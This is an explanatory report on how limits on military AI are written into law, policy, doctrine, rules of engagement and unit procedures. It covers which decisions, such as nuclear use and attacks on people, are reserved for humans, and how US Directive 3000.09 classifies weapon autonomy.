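# Writing limits on military AI into doctrine, policy and practice, including the decisions reserved for humans

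## What does it mean to codify limits on military AI?

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets, plan operations and guide weapons. Codifying limits on military AI means writing down how much of that work a machine may do on its own, and which decisions stay with a person however capable the machine becomes. These limits can appear in documents ranging from international treaties to a duty officer's checklist. A limit written only into a treaty does little to help an officer who has a strike to approve and needs to know what to check and when to refuse.

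*The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, urges the Australian Army to codify its use of AI "in doctrine, policy and practice", specify where human decision-making is "non-negotiable" and define acceptable levels of autonomy. Non-negotiable decisions are human-only, meaning that a rule forbids anyone to delegate them to a machine.

The profession of arms is military service viewed as a profession like medicine or law, with its own expertise, duties to society and standards of conduct. The Australian Defence Force's capstone doctrine defines members of the profession by their skill in "the ethical application and exercise of lethal force" for the nation. Sir John Hackett, a British general, and Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist, described soldiering in similar terms in the twentieth century. Lieutenant General Simon Stuart,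 as Chief of the Australian Army, named three pillars of the profession: jurisdiction (the service only the army provides), expertise, and self-regulation (setting and enforcing the profession's own standards). The article's argument that officers should lead policymakers instead of waiting for them is based on self-regulation.

According to the article, earlier technologies such as aircraft and nuclear weapons changed how armies fought but left the decisions to people, whereas AI encourages commanders to hand over parts of the decision, often to software whose workings they cannot inspect. This contrast is slightly overstated, because warships carry close-in guns such as Phalanx, which, as the article acknowledges, detect, track and fire on incoming missiles with minimal human input. The more serious concerns are the use of AI in attacks on people and its influence on the decisions people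 still make.

Speed adds to the pressure. In the US Army's Project Convergence experiments, software cut targeting and coordination from minutes to seconds. In 2026, The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, published an article with an imagined scenario in which a partner nation's model recommends a target. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. No standing operating procedure covers the case, so the commander improvises one. Australia's defence department had issued an AI policy that March, but according to the article it contains only principles and no operating standard for the officer making the decision. The scenario illustrates an argument and isn't evidence of how often this happens. The gap it describes is in published Australian doctrine, and outside readers can't check whether unpublished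 doctrine fills it.

### Weapons that act and software that advises

The US defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An AI decision-support system is software that proposes targets, assessments or plans to a human, who makes the decision. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares the two.

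People who use an autonomous weapon decide in advance what type of target it should detect. They load a target profile, which is a set of sensor readings that represents that type, and the weapon later matches particular objects or people to it. This does not require AI, and some analysts count landmines as autonomous weapons. Decision-support software instead gives its user information or advice. It may describe a situation, predict what an enemy will do or recommend an action, for example by ranking possible targets. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a chosen target reaches a given place.

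The same error can cause harm directly through an autonomous weapon or indirectly through a decision-support system. The ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) gives the example of software that looks for temporary command centres. If its training data poorly reflect local religious or cultural practices, it may mistake a peaceful gathering for enemy activity. An autonomous weapon that made this mistake would attack the gathering unless something stopped it. A decision-support system would flag the gathering to a user, and harm would follow only if a person accepted the result and acted on it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore conclude that limits on the weapon concern target types, area, duration and the means of stopping it, while limits on the decision-support system must ensure that users can challenge, correct or disregard what it proposes. The decision-support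 system is safer only if users do so, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that less likely.

The same equipment can also change category depending on its mode. In manual mode, the US Patriot air-defence system leaves the operator to engage the selected target, while in "auto-fire" mode it engages the target independently. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) separates software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets. It treats "last mile" targeting as a separate problem, because a weapon with little autonomy may lose its link to the operator on the way. A rule that names a type of equipment will therefore miss cases that a rule about functions and modes would catch. Decision-support systems have also had less scrutiny than weapons, and Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting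 Cycle*, note that most of the debate has concerned autonomous weapons.

### The targeting sequence

Militaries break an attack into steps, and a rule about human decisions has to apply to one or more of them. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) distinguishes deliberate targeting, which schedules action against known targets, from dynamic targeting, which handles targets that emerge during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess.

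In *find*, sensors or analysts detect something that might be a target. In *fix*, staff confirm what it is and exactly where it is. They then *track* it, watching it as it moves. The fourth step is itself called *target* and requires most of the judgement. Staff check the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They also estimate collateral damage and choose a weapon, and someone with the authority approves the attack. In *engage*, a crew or unit receives the order and carries it out. In *assess*, staff make a first estimate of the damage and may recommend another strike.

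The formal decision to attack falls in the fourth step, but the first three determine what the commander sees when making it. If software has found and identified the target, the commander decides using information that the software helped produce. The steps may also run in parallel. US doctrine already recognises that an aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons can complete the first five steps alone, with a much shorter coordination and approval process.

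Decision-support software can assist at any of the six steps. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets itself, so the last human decision is to activate it. "A human decided" can therefore mean that an officer approved an attack on one identified man, or that an officer released a weapon into an area hours before the attack without knowing whom it would target.

### The ladder of written rules

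At the top stands the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, and its three basic principles for attacks:

- Distinction: attackers must tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former.
- Proportionality: they may not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
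- Precautions: they must take constant care to spare civilians. That includes doing everything feasible to verify the target and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

The principles apply whatever tool the attacker uses. Below them come four further levels of writing, each closer to the strike.

| Level | Who writes it | How far it binds | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
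| Law | States, through treaties and through practice they accept as law | States and their forces; no commander can waive it | Years, often decades |
| Policy | A government or defence ministry | The armed forces, until the ministry changes it | Quickly if a minister wishes; in practice often years |
| Doctrine | Mostly officers on joint and service staffs | Commanders follow it but may depart from it on their own judgement | Months to years |
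| Rules of engagement | Usually military legal advisers, within political and military direction | Forces in a given operation, as orders | During the operation |
| Standing operating procedure | The unit's own staff | Members of the unit | As soon as the unit's commander approves a new version |

Lower levels may tighten what the higher ones allow but cannot loosen it. For example, according to a reservation recorded in NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), an earlier edition of the alliance's targeting doctrine, an entity may be on the no-strike list for policy reasons alone, so attacking it does not always violate the law. Similarly, a ministry may forbid a use of AI that the law would permit. An officer who ignores the ban breaks a binding rule but does not necessarily commit a war crime.

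Doctrine is the level that outsiders most easily misread, because it is authoritative but allows exceptions. The preface to the Joint Chiefs' targeting publication directs commanders to follow its doctrine unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. Allies also depart from shared doctrine. In a later edition of NATO's *AJP-3.9*, the United States reserves the right to follow its own doctrine because it defines a "target" more narrowly than the alliance does. A rule that reserves a decision for humans therefore allows exceptions if it exists only in doctrine, and a government that wants none has to put the rule in policy or law.

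Doctrine also tends to lag behind equipment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025) introduced timetables of 300 days for revising a joint publication and 100 days for changing one, but it gives no record of how often staffs meet them. The manual also bases joint doctrine on existing capabilities and validated lessons, which makes it hard to write rules for a system before units have it. Chapters on future challenges and joint doctrine notes partly address this problem, though the notes are temporary and carry no authority. Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, found only one publicly available doctrine that addressed autonomy in military systems, a British publication on unmanned aircraft.

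Rules of engagement adapt a limit to a single operation. Vestner describes them as a mix of political, military and legal requirements. Soldiers often receive only a simplified version on a card, which may leave out careful distinctions between kinds of AI.

### One limit on its way down

An officer could not apply the sentence "no attack on a person without a human decision" as it stands, though it sounds complete. The article in the *Australian Army Journal* suggests a similar sentence as a principle for doctrine.

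In law, the three principles govern whom an attacker may strike and how much care the attacker must take, but they do not contain the sentence. SIPRI (2024) reported growing support among states for a two-tiered approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. To make the sentence law, states would have to agree on which weapons and uses belong in each tier.

A defence ministry that adopts the sentence as policy must decide what it covers. A ship's gun that fires at a missile attacks only an object, but a drone that destroys a truck also attacks the driver inside, and the ministry has to say whether the rule covers him. It must also decide whether activating a weapon in the morning counts as the human decision for a death in the afternoon, and whether the rule applies to software that only ranks names.

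Doctrine writers then have to place the decision in the targeting sequence. If they put it in the fourth step, for example, they still need to say what the commander must know by then, because an officer who approves a nomination without knowing how the person was identified has decided very little. Vestner regards doctrine as the right place for such general constraints, including a ban on delegating certain functions, because it reaches every service.

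The rules of engagement for a particular operation add details that the writers of doctrine could not have known in advance. They can specify where and when a system may operate, which targets it may not engage, and in which situations an operator must refer the decision to a higher commander. For example, they might require a colonel's approval to use a system in a city but only a captain's in open desert.

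The unit's standing operating procedure turns all of this into actions. For example, an article in The Cove proposes that the operator read out the recommendation, the software's confidence score, the model's identity and the origin of its data, and that the commander acknowledge each before authorising the strike. The article offers this as a draft for units to try and does not report any trials.

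Part of the procedure may be written into the machine's settings. Vestner expects staff to direct AI systems by programming objectives and constraints, as they would give orders to a human subordinate. If a Patriot battery's procedure requires human approval for every shot, the battery must therefore also keep the system in manual mode, or its settings will not match the written rule.

Outsiders can only partly trace how principles become procedures. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), the US services' shared manual for this work, has restricted distribution, and a chart from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2025) marks some current joint publications as available online only to holders of a military access card. Public documents cover principles most fully and the procedures of the people who authorise strikes least, so a unit may have a rule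 that does not appear in them.

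## Which decisions should only a human make?

Proposals for limiting military AI repeatedly name six decisions that only a human should make: using nuclear weapons, attacking a person, judging whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable, setting the bounds within which a weapon may act, starting or escalating a war, and taking prisoners. Governments protect these decisions very unevenly. An absolute ban forbids delegating the decision to a machine under any circumstances, while a default forbids it unless a senior official grants a waiver. Much existing guidance is weaker than either, because it lets a machine do the work as long as a trained person supervises.

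### Using nuclear weapons

The strictest wording applies to nuclear weapons. In June 2022 the British Ministry of Defence promised, in its AI policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, to keep the country's nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. That July, the United States, Britain and France jointly committed, in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep human control and involvement for all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The US *Nuclear Posture Review* of October 2022 repeated this commitment for the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

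The word "informing" widens the commitment. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction. A rule that reserved only the launch decision for humans would have allowed software to replace Petrov. Soviet leaders would still have made the decision, but based on a false warning. The American, British and French wording covers Petrov's job as well as the leaders' decision.

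None of these commitments keeps AI out of nuclear command. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, AI could give leaders more time by processing satellite and radar signals for early warning. It could also help one state track another's nuclear forces. If the second state then doubted that its forces would survive a first strike, it would have a reason to build more of them.

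China did not join the 2022 paper, but in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Their understanding covers the decision but not the steps that inform it. It also provides no means of inspection, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may be unable to verify human control of each other's weapons. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would find it much harder to establish whether an officer or a program had assessed a warning. SIPRI (2025) found no dedicated governance framework for AI in nuclear systems.

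Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the annual law that sets defence policy, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. Those safeguards include the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". The section is law, but it uses "should", which is weaker than "shall", and its heading begins "Sense of Congress", a phrase that normally introduces an opinion. The heading is recorded in AGORA's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, an entry in a database of AI legislation.

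A firmer text came from the executive branch. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) accompanied a presidential memorandum, NSM-25, that October. It prohibited agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose of doing any of nine things:

- profiling, targeting or tracking people solely because they exercised their legal rights
- unlawfully suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer
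- unlawfully disadvantaging people because of traits such as ethnicity, sex, disability or religion
- detecting a person's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason
- inferring traits such as religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimating collateral damage and casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight
- making the final decision on a person's immigration status, including asylum
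- issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI without warning the reader
- removing a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use

PBS's *New AI rules for national security agencies* summarised the last item as a ban on systems that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons. The actual wording also protected the human role in warning and assessment.

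The list lasted about twenty months. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 doesn't name the framework, but the framework describes itself as fulfilling section 4.2 of NSM-25, so it almost certainly counts as associated guidance and no longer binds agencies. NSPM-11 doesn't mention nuclear weapons either. It orders a replacement policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both within 90 days. It doesn't require either to restore the nuclear prohibition, and outsiders cannot check whether the annex does.

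The Pentagon may still apply the rule under its own policies. In June, MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* described department policy as already barring the removal of humans from nuclear decisions. The rest of the public record consists of section 1638, the 2022 declarations and the understanding with China. All support human control, but none is an enforceable ban on delegating the decision.

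In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for fiscal year 2027 that would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The prohibition would be harder to repeal than the 2024 list but would cover less because it leaves out the steps that inform a launch decision. The draft also omits a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

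The draft is not law. Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that, as of October, the full House had passed its version but the Senate's had only cleared committee. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still listed negotiating and passing a joint text among Congress's unfinished business.

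### Attacking a person

No treaty in force expressly reserves the decision to attack a person for a human. The best-known proposal comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the law of armed conflict. In May 2021 it recommended that states ban autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people, and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, area, duration and scale, along with human supervision and a way to switch the weapon off.

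The ICRC restated its position in October 2023, when its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross". They urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The ICRC's recommendation allows no waiver, but the ICRC cannot bind states.

The law on landmines already makes a similar distinction. The 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention bans mines designed to explode from a person's presence, proximity or contact, but not mines designed to be set off by vehicles. The same reasoning applies to more complex weapons. An incoming missile has a distinctive speed, heat signature and path, while a person's status as a target depends on behaviour that sensors may misread. For example, they may not detect that a fighter is wounded or trying to surrender, or that someone carrying a rifle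 is a farmer.

*The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* calls for a distinction between "defensive, object-target autonomy" and "offensive, person-target autonomy". This combines two questions, whether a weapon is defensive and whether it targets people, so some weapons fit neither category. A drone that hunts parked radars is offensive but targets objects, while a border sentry gun is defensive but targets people. The ICRC's proposal would allow the drone within limits and ban the gun, because it depends only on what the weapon targets. The proposal doesn't settle whether a strike on a truck counts as an attack on the driver.

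US policy uses the distinction to decide how closely officials examine a weapon. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous attacks on people. It also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Certain supervised weapons that defend a base or vessel against fast or massed attacks are exempt from this review if they attack only materiel. NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

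Several senators wanted a firmer rule. MeriTalk reports that Elissa Slotkin's bill would bar autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorisation, while Adam Schiff's would give a designated commander ultimate authority over any use of force involving AI-enabled weapons. Mark Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defence bill (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The committee's text requires systems that let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A commander could arguably meet that standard by activating a weapon and answering for the results, so it is looser than Slotkin's requirement.

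All of these rules concern weapons. An officer satisfies each of them by approving a named man as a target from a list that software has ranked, even if he takes only seconds to do so.

### Judging proportionality and precautions

The rules on precautions in the law of armed conflict bind people. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions imposes them on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* likewise treats them as obligations on people and does not require weapons to make legal determinations.

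Lawyers disagree about when a person must judge the proportionality of an autonomous weapon's attacks. Some think a commander can do so when activating the weapon, provided that the judgement remains sound for as long as the weapon operates. Others think a person must judge each strike. The Protocol, drafted in the 1970s, doesn't settle the point.

The October 2024 list came closest to a specific rule, but it restricted only one part of the task. The framework allowed AI to help estimate civilian harm if developers had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw it, but it did not mention judging whether that harm was excessive. These are different kinds of work. Software might calculate that a strike on a command post would probably kill four civilians, and officers could later compare that figure with the result. Whether four deaths are excessive depends on the command post's military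 value, which can't be measured in the same unit as deaths. With the framework gone, NSPM-11 supplies only a general requirement that AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

### Setting target types, area and duration

A commander who doesn't approve each strike must decide in advance what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input. The directive and the ICRC's recommendation both assume that a person has chosen the limits, but neither expressly forbids a commander from accepting limits that planning software proposes.

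Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, describes this as the point where commanders exercise their judgement. If a commander authorises a system to attack certain kinds of target within set parameters, and the system stays within them, he has delegated execution but remains responsible for the decision. That is plausible when the limits are narrow. A commander who releases a weapon against air-defence radars in an empty stretch of desert for an hour can foresee roughly what it will strike. If he releases it against "military vehicles" across a province for a week, he can foresee very little, and his assessment of the risk to civilians will be out of date within hours. A rule that reserves this decision for humans therefore has little effect unless it also restricts how broad the limits can be.

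### Starting or escalating hostilities

Constitutions divide the authority to go to war among people and do not mention machines. In the United States, Congress has the power to declare war and the president commands the forces. The British and Australian governments can commit troops without a vote in parliament. No official could lawfully hand that authority to software, but the prohibition is implicit. The October 2024 framework referred to the president's authority to decide when to order military operations, but none of its nine prohibitions covered delegating that decision to AI.

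Software is more likely to influence a decision to go to war than to make it. Filler identifies two ways this could happen. Leaders may treat a prediction as an authoritative finding, so that a confident warning of imminent attack makes a first strike seem technically necessary. Forecasts can also reduce several possible futures to one apparently objective probability, which makes preventive war look like risk management. Filler argues that uncertainty has historically encouraged restraint. His argument is conceptual and does not rest on a documented case of AI advice leading a government into war.

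Escalation can also begin at a much lower level. Rules of engagement generally allow a unit to fire in self-defence when it sees hostile intent, and two opposing units with autonomous weapons might each interpret the other's movements as an attack. Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt raise this risk in *Taming the Killer Robot* and suggest that states agree on guidelines for how their systems interact. Without waiting for such an agreement, a force could forbid its autonomous weapons to fire first outside an existing conflict. That order would make explicit what is now only implied, that the decision to fire first in such cases is reserved for humans.

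### Detaining people and accepting surrender

The law forbids attacking anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. When there is doubt about whether a captive is a prisoner of war, the Third Geneva Convention requires a "competent tribunal" to decide. The Fourth Convention requires a regular procedure, with a right of appeal, for interning civilians in occupied territory. Commanders cannot waive these duties. The conventions were written on the assumption that people would carry them out, but they do not explicitly ban using a machine.

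The October 2024 framework restricted AI less in detention than in immigration. It prohibited AI from making the final decision on an asylum claim, but it did not guarantee a human decision when someone was classified as a suspected terrorist, even if the classification affected that person's liberty. Software that made such classifications was labelled "high-impact", and agencies could use it if they assessed the risks, tested the system and trained its operators.

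Soldiers can already surrender to a drone when a human operator is watching. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender, and its operators guided him to their lines. A weapon without an operator would have to recognise such gestures itself. If it could not, commanders could not lawfully use it against people where surrender is likely, even without a special rule on AI.

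### Do the arguments for a human decision hold up?

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the responsibility argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and considers three candidates. He argues that the programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the risks and the machine later learned to behave in ways they could not predict. It is also unfair to blame the commander for a choice that the machine made itself. The machine cannot be responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concludes that using the weapon is wrong if nobody is responsible for the deaths it causes.

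Filler denies that the technology creates such a gap. A commander who uses a system he cannot reliably understand in a given setting is culpable for doing so, just as a ship's captain is responsible for a collision that happens while she sleeps. Filler adds that human decisions under stress are also opaque, and a machine may leave better records.

This answers much of Sparrow's case, but supporters of autonomy may object to it. It makes the commander responsible by ruling out unpredictable weapons, which are the weapons Sparrow had in mind. A narrower gap in responsibility remains in criminal law. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a court may have nobody to convict when a carefully tested weapon kills civilians by mistake, as is also true when an ordinary missile malfunctions.

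Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, defends autonomous weapons because they might obey the law better than soldiers do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argues that a robot doesn't feel anger or want revenge, and that it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot because it doesn't need to protect itself. He cites a US Army survey from Iraq in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported mistreating non-combatants.

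Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", which checks each proposed attack against legal constraints and blocks those that fail. In direct reply to Sparrow, it also includes a "responsibility adviser", which makes the operator explicitly accept responsibility before a mission.

Galliott and colleagues make a related case against a pre-emptive ban, arguing that military AI can be more selective and so reduce casualties. Filler, too, accepts that a commander who rejects a more precise system may cause avoidable deaths. But the survey that Arkin cites measures only human failures, and a comparison with machines has to include their error rates among real civilians. Filler also objects that supporters mistake "consistency for morality". A machine applies its rule the same way every time, even where the rule is wrong, and it cannot show mercy.

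Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, argued in 2013 that a machine that selects people to kill violates their dignity by treating them as objects, because nobody has considered whether each of them should die. On this view, even a perfectly accurate weapon would be wrong. That explains why the ICRC draws its line at weapons that target people, when concern about accuracy alone would rule out only unreliable ones. Critics reply that an artillery shell doesn't consider its victims either, and that armies fire shells at areas without knowing who is there. The argument therefore supports reserving decisions to attack people for humans, but it also implies that much of what armies already do is wrong.

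The most practical objection to human-only rules is that some defences must act faster than a person can decide. This objection is strongest when the target is an object, such as a missile. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate hearing that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating". The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports his example of a space-based interceptor that would destroy a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it released decoys. A person might not have time to approve that shot.

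The interceptor would attack an object, so the ICRC's ban on targeting persons wouldn't cover it. But if the system misclassified a missile test or satellite launch as an attack, it would shoot down another nuclear power's rocket. Restricting a weapon to objects therefore doesn't ensure that humans make the decisions about war. Rules for such a system need to reserve the decision to activate it for humans and specify how high international tension must be before they may do so.

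James Carlini, a technology consultant, argues in International Policy Digest that rivals will ignore ethical limits, so a country that adopts them gives up speed and possibly deterrence. His article is an opinion piece and does not measure how much a country would lose by adopting any particular limit. Treaty practice gives his argument some support. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the mine ban convention, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined it.

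However, how much a military gives up by reserving a decision for humans depends on the decision. A government loses little by keeping humans in charge of nuclear use, since it designs its forces to survive an attack and retaliate afterwards. Even the Soviet Union, whose Perimeter system was meant to guarantee retaliation if its leaders died, reportedly kept duty officers involved in the final step. A ban on autonomous attacks on people could be a greater disadvantage if an enemy jams the links between drones and their operators. Carlini's argument is strongest in that case, but a force would still have legal duties towards civilians and people who surrender.

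### Absolute bans and waivable defaults

The existing texts differ both in how strict their wording is and in how easily someone can set them aside.

| Text | What it protects | Type of limit | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| British, French and US commitments, 2022 | Human control of nuclear use; the joint paper includes the steps that inform it | Absolute wording, political commitment | Each government |
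| Biden–Xi understanding, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Absolute wording, political commitment | Either government |
| October 2024 framework, nuclear item | Human role in informing and executing nuclear decisions | Absolute ban in policy | The president, who rescinded its parent memorandum |
| October 2024 framework, casualty estimates | Testing and trained oversight | Condition on AI use | The president, by the same order |
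| Section 1638, fiscal year 2025 | Human action in carrying out nuclear decisions | Statement of policy in law | Congress |
| Senate committee draft, fiscal year 2027 | The decision to launch or detonate | Absolute ban, if enacted | Congress |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Human judgment over the use of force | General standard with a senior review | The deputy secretary can waive the review |
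| ICRC recommendation, 2021 | Attacks on persons by autonomous weapons | Absolute ban, proposed only | Not in force |
| Additional Protocol I | People who surrender | Absolute duty that doesn't mention AI | No commander |

The framework put its waiver procedure among the risk-management practices for high-impact uses and included none for the nine prohibitions. Officials therefore could not make exceptions to the nuclear rule, but a new president could remove it without Congress. Only Congress can repeal Section 1638, but that section prohibits very little. The Senate draft would be the first of these American texts to put a categorical nuclear ban into statute.

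A waiver lets a force respond to a situation that the rule's drafters did not foresee, and it identifies the official who allowed the exception. Gillibrand's bill uses this approach for some "high-consequence actions", which would need senior Pentagon approval. Under Directive 3000.09, the deputy secretary of defence may waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of "urgent military need".

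That test would be useless for nuclear weapons, because any government considering using them would believe its need was urgent. It is also a weak safeguard for attacks on people, since commanders can claim urgent need in most wars. If a ministry wants a default for such attacks, it could limit each waiver to a named operation and a fixed period, and require the official who grants it to record the reasons.

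## How can acceptable levels of autonomy be defined?

A government that reserves certain decisions for humans still has to say how much a weapon may do by itself. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is probably the most detailed published attempt. It sorts weapons by what the operator must decide and requires senior officials to approve many of the more autonomous ones. Another approach is to limit the conditions in which a weapon operates, such as the type of target, the area and the length of time.

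### Which version is in force

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the directive in November 2012. The latest published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. NSPM-11 ordered an update by 3 September 2026, but no new version had appeared publicly by early December. The Pentagon may have finished one without publishing it. Under a 2023 law it must tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), but the committees need not tell the public. The 2023 text is the best available guide to the rules, though it may be out of date.

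Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether the 90-day deadline left enough time to analyse the risks to American troops, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' drone programmes together. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operating capability.

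The 2023 revision of DoD Directive 3000.09 changed less than the 2026 one might. An official described it as "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon technology website. One reason for the revision was that the department has to reissue its directives periodically, as the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* explains. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, told Breaking Defense that the approval requirements had not changed. A new working group would prepare the paperwork for the senior officials who decide.

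Two wording changes still matter. The 2012 version let supervised autonomous weapons defend crewed ships and bases without senior review if they did not select humans as targets. The 2023 version limits this exemption to weapons that engage only "materiel" (military equipment), but extends it to the protection of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The 2012 version also required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not select new targets after losing its communications link. The 2023 version omits this explicit requirement and leaves the matter to its definitions.

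### What the directive covers

The directive governs how the Defense Department designs, buys, tests, fields and uses autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It covers non-lethal as well as lethal force. It does not apply to:

- cyber capabilities
- unarmed platforms
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

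Unguided shells are excluded because they do not select targets, and wire-guided missiles because an operator steers them. Mines do attack without an operator's decision, but they are excluded because separate policies and treaties cover them.

The last exclusion leaves the largest gap. Software that ranks targets for an officer is not, on an ordinary reading, a weapon system, so a headquarters could rely on it heavily without the directive applying. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the directive should also cover the software that assigns targets and commands drones. Its proposed definition includes any "agent" that can select and engage targets by itself, whether the agent is in a munition or in the program directing the munition.

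The proposal would cover a program that matched drones to targets and launched them, but not one that recommended a target and waited for an officer to agree, because the officer would still intervene before the attack. Decision-support software would therefore need its own rule even if the Pentagon adopted the proposal.

### How the three categories work

The directive names three categories: autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous. An operator-supervised system is also autonomous, because it selects and engages targets itself, but its operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

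A semi-autonomous system is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It can still be highly automated. Its software may find and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones, control when the weapon fires and guide it to impact. The operator must keep control of which targets the system engages.

The boundary therefore depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The Department of Defense's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. A particular model of tank does not qualify. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only the eight tanks an officer has selected at a crossroads, but autonomous if he tells it to attack any tank of that model, because the weapon then selects which tanks to attack.

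Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when the operator can no longer choose between the objects that the seeker detects. The directive still classes them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the seeker's "acquisition basket", the area in which it can find a target when it switches on. The directive sets no minimum probability. A missile that easily meets the definition when fired at one ship in an empty sea may not meet it when fired towards a crowded harbour.

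### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term". The right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. People must be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to control it manually. A commander can therefore meet the standard with a weapon that chooses its own targets.

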